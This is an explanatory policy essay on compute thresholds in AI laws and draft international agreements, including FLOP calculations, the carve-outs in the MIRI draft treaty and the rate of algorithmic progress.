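# Compute thresholds in AI agreements and their treatment of military and smaller training runs

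## What a compute threshold is and what it can leave out

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation, written into a law or an international agreement, that determines which AI training runs a rule applies to. A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training runs include pre-training, the long first run over a large and varied body of data, and post-training, which follows it and includes fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning.

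Governments already use compute thresholds to identify which developers must report to them. Several draft international agreements would also prohibit training runs above a set size, a limit known as a compute cap. Runs below the cap would stay lawful, and a draft may also exempt runs by armed forces or by a body that the parties approve. The effect of a cap therefore depends on what developers can do with the runs it still allows. Earlier treaties on naval, nuclear, conventional and chemical arms all left out some categories at first.

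### Counting the operations

The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a chip performs during the run. FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article first published in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the reading on the speedometer. Four quantities give the total for a run:

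FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Take a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, or about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format FP16. Assume 40% utilisation and 100 days of training, which is 8.64 million seconds:

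10,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The same cluster would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days and 10^26 after about 292 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass 10^26 in 29 days. Utilisation is probably the hardest of the four inputs to verify, because an outsider can count chips but normally has to take this figure from the developer's own records. The total is proportional to utilisation, so at 30% the example comes to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, therefore recommends that developers report two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design, so that any mismatch would be visible.

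Deciding which computation to count toward the total is a legal choice as much as a technical one. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and all later training. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data before release. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one once somebody fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The choice matters more as developers move effort into later stages. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put roughly 20% of the computation for its R1 model into post-training, according to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues.

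### Why lawmakers count computation

Lawmakers count the computation used to train a model because it roughly tracks what the model will be able to do. Researchers have found relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a fairly smooth curve as computation, parameters and data increase together. Performance on particular tasks is much less regular. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way the tests score answers. Computation is therefore a proxy, and its use as a measure of risk is disputed, but it has practical advantages that the alternatives lack.

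One advantage of a compute threshold is that it can be applied before a model is trained. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large run starts, and Erben and colleagues estimate that it will typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that the model will cross a given threshold. A test for dangerous abilities can't be run until there is a model to test. Early notice is convenient for a reporting rule, but a prohibition depends on it, because if a breach is discovered only after training, the forbidden model already exists.

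Computation also leaves records. Cloud companies already log chip-hours, chip types and power draw to bill their customers. An inspector could in principle use these logs to check a developer's declared total without seeing its code or data.

The hardware also makes compute practical to regulate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes computation as detectable, because large runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power; excludable, because governments can restrict who buys advanced chips; and quantifiable. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, while advanced chips come from a concentrated industry. The chips are also expensive enough that training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, small firms and individual researchers without an explicit exception.

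### Duties above the line, or a ban above it

Every compute threshold in the laws described below triggers duties. Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets this condition. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The threshold does not forbid larger training runs, and regulators can also classify a model below it as a systemic risk on their own assessment.

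The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets its threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

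New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form on March 27, 2026. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) page gives the same 10^26 threshold and the same rule for counting later training, effective January 1, 2027. The state has opened its registration portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that large developers are to register by that date.

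Under one clause of the Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of costs. The wording is close to that of a ban, but a developer that files and pays may do training runs of any size.

Both state laws were still standing at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed on November 18 to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems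 to build better AI systems. That would be closer to a real limit. In Congress, the sponsor of a frontier AI bill was reworking it to add disclosure and audit requirements on the same practice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those requirements would again be duties rather than a limit.

No agreement capping AI training appears to have been in force in early December 2026. The November deals closest in subject do not restrict training. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) describes a ten-country declaration on secure supply chains, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes an unwritten understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

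A compute threshold that works well enough for triggering duties may work badly as a cap, because its mistakes do more harm. If a reporting threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on paperwork, and if it misses a dangerous one, the regulator may have another way to reach it. A cap stops the harmless project outright and leaves a dangerous run just below it lawful, unless the agreement has another rule that covers such runs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only to identify models that deserve a closer look, whereas a bare cap uses it to decide which training runs are allowed.

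An agreement can reduce the problem by setting two thresholds. It prohibits training runs above the upper one, the cap. It permits runs between the cap and a lower monitoring threshold only if the developer reports them, obtains approval or accepts monitoring.

### Three kinds of carve-out

A carve-out is any category that an agreement leaves outside its limit. A treaty might set a cap at 10^25 FLOP and a monitoring threshold at 10^23 (both figures are invented).

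A *size floor* exempts activity below a certain size from the treaty's duties. For example, a university laboratory that trains a model on 200 H100-equivalents for a week, again at 40% utilisation, uses about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. That is below the monitoring threshold, so the laboratory reports nothing and no inspector visits. Existing laws in California and New York have a revenue floor as well as a compute floor, and most of their heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

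An *exemption* has no end date and depends on who acts or for what purpose. If the treaty "does not apply to training by the armed forces of a party", a navy may run the 10,000-chip cluster from the worked example for the same 100 days and reach 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the cap. A company that did the same would breach the treaty.

Existing state laws already contain milder exemptions. California and New York both exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. Under New York's Act, only nongovernmental bodies can be frontier developers. The Act also exempts qualifying academic research by the state's accredited colleges and universities.

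A *deferral* leaves a category for a later stage or a later negotiation. The treaty might cap pre-training from its first day and have the parties promise to negotiate a protocol on reinforcement learning within three years. Until they conclude one, a developer can stop pre-training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then use as much compute as it likes for reinforcement learning. Unlike an exemption, a deferral means the parties have accepted that the category belongs under the limit, but if the later talks fail, the category stays uncapped, just as it would under an exemption.

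More than one of these labels can apply to a single text. California's legislature set a floor to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also wrote in its findings that models from such companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The result is a size floor with something like a deferral, but with no date or promise to act. The law does require a state department to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions.

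### Why negotiators want carve-outs

The most obvious reason to leave out smaller runs is the workload, since each lowering of a threshold brings in more runs, and somebody has to file, read and check the reports. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the lower one would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They think a threshold works best when it singles out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. An agreement meant to stop dangerous runs, and not only to study the leading models, cannot rely too heavily on that advice, but its inspectors would also have limited capacity.

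Privacy is another reason to set the threshold high. Smaller runs take place in universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses, often on rented machines, so a low threshold would mean inspecting many people who pose no danger. Cloud companies may resist checks that expose their clients' confidential work. States and leading developers also fear that an inspector sent to confirm a FLOP total will learn what a model is for or how they trained it. California lets developers redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but a defence ministry is likely to want more protection than that.

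Some categories also cannot be checked at present. Ansari finds that the thresholds in current regulation rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that there is no independent technical way to confirm them. Power readings can reveal a large computing site, but by themselves they are not enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. The tools that a treaty would need most, such as meters built into the chips or cryptographic proof of what a run did, are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and then another 4 years to spread widely enough.

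Negotiators may exclude a category of training runs that they can't check, on the ground that only honest parties would follow a rule nobody can verify. Or they may defer covering those runs until the tools to check them exist, which leaves open the possibility of including them later. Either choice leaves a gap where cheating would be hardest to detect.

The hardest reason to argue with for exempting military runs may be that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a government that refuses to open its military laboratories can stay away. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of advanced AI, as VOA reported in November. Domestic lawmakers face the same pressure. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 only on condition that the legislature agree to amend it. Negotiators may therefore have to accept an exemption to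 get any cap at all. But an exemption written for one party normally applies to the others too, so a state that insists on exempting its own military runs has to accept the same exemption for its rivals.

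## What the draft agreements cap and what they leave free

The proposals to cap AI training come from researchers and advocacy groups rather than governments. All would limit computation, but the proposed caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and one group would let government institutes set the figure. Most proposals also set a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins.

### Six proposals compared

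The oldest of the six, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), offers world leaders a short template treaty. The treaty prohibits AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. Between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show that it follows safeguards such as outside audits and information security. The treaty also prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in most or all domains, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. This second ban covers a dangerous model trained below the cap, but in practice a government could apply it only after testing the finished model, or if the developer had announced what it was trying to build.

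*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. It also sets a separate cap for post-training and requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

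*A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and three co-authors, and the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) set a much higher cap of 10^27 FLOP. Both require licences from 10^25 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares the thresholds in eight proposals. Both also limit computing speed. *A Narrow Path* prohibits speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), and *Keep the Future Human* prohibits speeds above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000). A speed limit slows down anyone who ignores the cap. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a run needs more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, even with every chip working at its top speed. Aguirre treats prohibition as mainly an international matter because developers can generally get around a local ban by moving.

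*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mostly covers ways to stop a large training run, such as limits built into chips, chip registries and production quotas. Koopmanschap and Barten list this proposal's cap as 10^25 FLOP, but the paper mentions that figure only as an example of an initial ceiling in regulatory proposals, and crossing the ceiling would "trigger higher scrutiny", not a ban.

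*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty with no fixed cap. Government AI safety institutes would choose a threshold, and developers above it would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause work on it. Otherwise a run of any size could go ahead.

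| Proposal | Prohibited | Supervised | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Above 10^24 FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence at any size | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | Below 10^21 FLOP |
| *A Narrow Path* | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | Licence above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s | Below both licensing thresholds |
| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Licence above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Below both licensing thresholds |
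| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No firm figure; 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling | Chip tracking and licensing, with no second FLOP figure | Runs below the ceiling |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP; post-training above 10^23 | Approval and inspection above 10^22 FLOP | Below 10^22 FLOP |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Nothing by size alone; a pause if auditors find unacceptable risk | Above a threshold that safety institutes would set | Below that threshold |

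The 10,000-chip cluster from the earlier example reaches 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft would both prohibit that run, while *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would require a licence for it. A university laboratory that uses 100 H100-equivalents for two weeks, again at 40% utilisation, reaches 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and would need no permission under *A Narrow Path* or Aguirre's plan. Under Miotti's treaty it would have to demonstrate its safeguards, and under the MIRI draft it would need written approval before it started. Both drafts' cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and a hundredth of California's, so they would prohibit some runs too small to trigger the duties in those laws.

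The two drafts that use the 10^24 figure count operations differently. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers now do much of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and the treaty has no rule for converting them, so on a literal reading those operations would not count. The MIRI draft counts either the FP16 equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, which removes any advantage in switching formats. Aguirre's definitions, published with *Keep the Future Human*, are broader. They include data preparation, fine-tuning, and the computation other AI models used to produce the training data, going back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. A developer that trained a small model on the output of a large one would have to add the large model's computation to its total.

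The drafts also differ over existing models. Miotti's treaty prohibits developing, possessing or using systems above the cap. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and many of their developers have released the weights (the model's parameters) for anyone to download. They consider it infeasible to stop people using those models, so the MIRI draft leaves their use lawful and restricts only further training. This is more realistic, but it means the most capable models anyone can lawfully run are well above the cap on new ones.

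### Article IV of the MIRI draft

Article IV contains the draft's rules on training. A Coalition Technical Body would administer them under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China.

Under paragraph 1, each party agrees not to conduct training runs above 10^24 FLOP or permit them anywhere in its jurisdiction. A tighter limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer can't avoid the tighter limit by describing the work as a new pre-training run. The post-training limit is well below recent practice. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a fifth of that went into post-training, as in the estimate Erben and colleagues cite, the post-training alone took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit.

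Paragraph 2 covers runs above 10^22 FLOP. Before such a run starts, the party must submit all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and give the technical body supervised access to all the data. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the facility, and either side may refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, which the technical body must maintain under paragraph 5. During training, the technical body may monitor the run, request saved copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

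Under this licensing system, Washington and Beijing can each veto a training run, and the requirement starts at a very low level of compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap at around $1 million. At the same price per operation, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. A research group in Brazil with a grant of that size would need American and Chinese inspectors to visit and sign before it could begin. Rich countries have many such groups, so the number of inspectors could become a serious practical limit.

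Another version of the text, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, is somewhat more lenient toward developers. If the agency in charge does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. The agency also keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Under the MIRI report's text, the technical body shares this information with the United States and China so that each can check compliance independently. Sharing it would help the two countries trust the agreement, but it would worry any third country with valuable commercial or military work in the supervised range.

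Paragraph 3 allows training runs below 10^22 FLOP to proceed without oversight or approval. But a separate article restricts research into better training methods, so a small run that tests a new algorithm could still breach the agreement.

Under paragraph 4, the technical body may authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, along with anything else its Director-General deems safe. It may let these activities exceed the cap of 10^24 FLOP under its oversight, and may adopt a presumption of approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Such exceptions are reasonable, since a model that only steers a car could take a lot of computation to train without learning to do much else. But the paragraph sets no upper limit in FLOP and no technical test of what is safe. A medical model trained on a large body of general text might acquire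 general abilities, and the FLOP total would not be enough to detect them. Safety evaluations may be the hardest category to contain, because researchers sometimes deliberately give a model a dangerous ability in order to study it.

The main protection against a careless exception is therefore political. In the MIRI report's text, any member of the Executive Council can veto an exception. The website version requires a two-thirds vote of the Council. With two members, both would have to agree, but in a council of nine, six could approve a run above the cap even if the United States or China objected.

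### The floor of 16 chips

A limit on total FLOP is hard to enforce without monitoring the chips. Article V of the MIRI draft therefore requires parties to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where other parties can monitor its use. Smaller clusters can stay where they are and need not be monitored.

Scher and colleagues calculated how far a developer could get on 16 unmonitored chips. They assumed 50% utilisation and the 8-bit format FP8, in which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second, twice its FP16 speed:

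16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about 7.3 days

Reaching the cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about two years, 100 times as long as reaching 10^22 FLOP. The paper calls its assumptions realistic but optimistic, so most developers would be slower. At FP16 and 40% utilisation, the same chips need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24.

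The floor on monitoring protects the main cap fairly well. On the faster assumptions, a developer would need about 117 H100-equivalents to reach 10^24 FLOP within 100 days, seven times what it may keep unmonitored. It could stay within the unmonitored limit and train for two years instead, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that a run that long would be unprecedented and that others might detect it.

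Monitoring facilities does much less to protect the post-training limit. Sixteen chips reach 10^23 FLOP in about 73 days. A group could download an existing model whose original training used far more than 10^24 FLOP, and in that time give it as much further training as the agreement allows anyone. If the group kept going, it would break the ban without ever using a monitored facility. It would already have broken the rules after the first week by failing to report the run, but the other parties would have to learn of this from whistleblowers, sales records or intelligence work. The gap matters because the downloaded model already has the abilities from its original training, so a modest amount of extra training may improve it substantially.

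Closing the gap would mean lowering the floor, and Scher and colleagues accept that it might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. That would double all of these times, to about five months for the post-training limit. They chose 16 partly because few individuals own that many chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. MIRI concedes that even 16 chips are probably too few to monitor reliably.

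### Why the MIRI thresholds are so low

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is below what developers near the frontier had already used by August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 builds on, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI set the cap this low mainly because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research on its own. Scaling laws are not enough to work this out, because it is hard to tell from a lower prediction error whether a model has abilities such as designing a weapon, and because the laws assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP, combined with the methods available before the agreement, is not enough to produce superintelligence.

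MIRI also thinks leading models may already be close to some dangerous abilities. AI companies have said they can't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI imagines that negotiating the agreement would delay it by one or two years, during which the computation needed for a given level of ability would fall by about a factor of three a year. A low cap leaves some margin for this decline.

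MIRI set the post-training limit at 10^23 FLOP because governments can't recall models that people have already downloaded, but they can try to prevent large modifications to them. It set the monitoring threshold at 10^22 FLOP because hobbyists would not cross it by accident and because models of that size have so far appeared harmless. Supervising runs above the monitoring threshold would also let the technical body see early any progress in training methods made despite the research ban.

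An obvious objection is that these limits are too low. MIRI does not regard today's frontier models as dangerous in the relevant sense, yet its cap would prohibit building new models that are much smaller. Some of those models would be useful in medicine or science, and paragraph 4 would allow them only if the technical body agreed. A low cap also requires more of the governments that have to sign, above all the United States, which would give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

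MIRI replies that setting the cap too high is worse than setting it too low. If the cap is too low, the world loses some benefits until the parties raise it, though people could still use existing models, including those above the cap. If it is too high, somebody may train a system that nobody can contain. Scher and colleagues add that waiting for clearer signs of danger would make control harder, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police the running of models as well as their training, which requires much more invasive monitoring.

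This is a good argument for leaving a wide margin, but it does not single out 10^24 FLOP. The same reasoning would support a cap of 10^23, and *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which also aim to prevent superintelligence, set a figure 1,000 times higher than 10^24. The case for 10^24 in particular rests on experience with models already in wide use in 2025. The cap lies just below the compute used to train them, so a run at the cap, using the methods of that time, should produce nothing more capable. MIRI says it aims to prevent superintelligence, not to freeze AI at its present level, but it recommends staying below the current frontier as a precaution because it cannot tell how far above the frontier the danger starts.

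The low cap also makes enforcement harder, a problem to which MIRI gave little weight. It leaves fewer dangerous runs lawful, but the smaller runs it prohibits are easier to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips is much harder to notice than a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips.

### A laboratory above the cap

Several proposals would let one international laboratory train models above a limit that binds everyone else. Scholefield and colleagues' review describes three. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would have the sole right to develop models above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks.) A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the same right above 10^23 FLOP and unconditionally prohibit models above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A third plan, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, sets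 limits by risk instead of FLOP. Only a joint laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" risk, and it would have to stop at an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safety and control methods existed.

Miotti's treaty is vaguer on this point. The parties would promise to negotiate the creation of an international agency that would enforce the treaty and research highly powerful AI systems. The agency could lift the cap if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The article on the agency leaves unclear whether the agency could train above the cap while gathering that evidence.

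If governments ever want to lift the cap, somebody must first learn how to control more powerful systems, and such a laboratory may be needed because experiments on small models may not be enough. A single laboratory would also have no competitor to race against. Scholefield and colleagues report that a shared research programme could encourage states to join an agreement and help attract technical staff to the body that runs it.

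But supporters of a cap worry most about a superintelligence escaping human control, and one that could escape a company's control could also escape a consortium's. Scher and colleagues reject joint development for this reason, arguing that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". The threshold is also hard to choose. If the cap is low enough that crossing it is clearly safe, governments will ask why they can't cross it for their own important projects, but if it is high enough that crossing it might be catastrophic, the consortium should not cross it either.

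The objection is weaker for harms other than loss of control. A consortium with good security is less likely than a careless company to let criminals use its model, and it is freer to stop for a year when a test goes badly. Who does the training therefore matters a great deal for misuse and racing, but for loss of control it matters only to the extent that the consortium is slower and more careful. An exemption also sets an awkward precedent, because a defence ministry can cite its own expert staff and tight security to justify training above the cap.

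Bilge's treaty reduces the problem by capping the laboratory itself, although the cap is 250 times the level at which the laboratory's special rights begin. Scholefield and colleagues propose no exemption for an international research institute, so its models would face the same audits as everyone else's. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions, along with a strong record of solving alignment problems. Until then, their cap has no standing exemption for an international laboratory. Unless the technical body authorised a larger run under paragraph 4, researchers would have to build that record with existing models and new ones below 10^24 FLOP.

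## How runs below the cap become more capable

A cap in FLOP limits how much computation a developer may use, but developers keep learning to do more with the same amount by improving their model designs, training procedures and data. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the computation needed to reach a given capability falls over time. As a result, a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models each year, even if every developer obeys the cap.

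### The erosion of a fixed cap

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A run of size C carried out t years from now then matches a run of this size today:

C × g^t

Solving for t gives the time that a run at the cap needs to match a larger run of today:

t = ln(larger run ÷ cap) ÷ ln(g)

A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which California's duties begin, uses 100 times as much compute as the cap of 10^24 FLOP in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI draft allows. If g is 3, a run at the cap catches up in ln 100 ÷ ln 3, or about 4.2 years. It needs 2.6 years if g is 6, 1.7 years if g is 16 and 1.1 years if g is 60.

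To hold capability steady instead, the parties would have to divide the cap by g every year. At g = 3, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 within three years, which is why the procedure for adjusting a threshold matters. At g = 16, it would have to fall to about 2.4 × 10^20 over the same period, far below the level at which supervision begins under the MIRI draft.

The formula treats g as the same for small and large runs and as constant over time. Neither assumption is safe.

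### How researchers estimate the rate

The MIRI draft uses a rate of 3, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They compared how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text from two standard collections. To estimate the yearly gain, they fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each unit of data counts for more each year. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes g about 2.7, usually rounded to 3, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

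This estimate is now mostly of historical interest, since it stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training. The effects of better methods and bigger budgets are also hard to separate statistically, because developers adopted both at the same time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written by a co-author of the study, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

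Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and broader tests. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its training computation F in this way:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k they needed models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all of them versions of Meta's Llama. The average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so

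g = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k, which was estimated from just 12 models. The first two Llama families give rates of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Across the three families, plausible values range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

The same paper reports that frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on the capability scale. It estimates that with training computation held fixed, better algorithms and data alone would still have added about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, freezing the size of training runs would only roughly halve the pace of progress.

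The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of levels on the index, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less training computation than any earlier model. The median slope gives a g of 16, and a weighted average gives about 60. After also considering other research, the author expects a g of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

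The slopes range from a factor of about 2 a year at one capability level to 30,000 at another. Some of this variation comes from which companies happened to release models at each level. For example, xAI's Grok 3 reached one level about a week before Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used far less computation, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. A reader objected in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* that such models drove the result. The author reran the analysis without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer estimate. Readers also pointed out that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

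MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures how fast developers reproduce an ability that already exists. They can learn from the leader's example and train on the output of its model. Advancing the frontier without extra computation is harder. Developers training at the cap could probably catch up with today's best models at something like MIRI's rate, but would then improve more slowly.

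Epoch AI compared these and other estimates and settled on a best guess of 10, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The table applies the formula to each estimate.

| Estimate | g | Range of g | Years for 10^24 to match today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 | 4.2 (2.5 to 7.9) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.6 (1.2 to never) |
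| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 | 2.0 (1.2 to 6.6) |
| MIRI, median | 16 | | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | | 1.1 |
| MIRI, overall view | 20 | 2 to 200 | 1.5 (0.9 to 6.6) |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three sources that put the rate at 3 or 4. Their agreement is weak evidence, because one is the 2024 study, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is based on the falling price of running models rather than training them. A negotiator could reasonably plan for a fixed cap to lose a factor of 100 within two to four years, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise estimate.

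### Whether the rate would survive a cap

All these figures come from years when training compute for notable models was also growing by a factor of about 4 a year. This matters because some improvements may help only in large runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea by training old and new designs side by side at small scale. Most individual changes reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. But switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced it by a factor of about 8 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one that took larger runs to reach. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, they estimated a total gain since 2012 of about 3,360 times. The transformer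 and a better balance between model size and amount of data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20 times.

A cap of 10^24 FLOP would not undo those gains, since runs of that size are already large enough to benefit from them. But if part of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, that part would end once runs stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, may slow algorithmic progress substantially. They add that improvements that look modest in small experiments are hard to discover without large experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as a developer has enough computation to exploit them. In that case, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would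 do little for runs at the cap.

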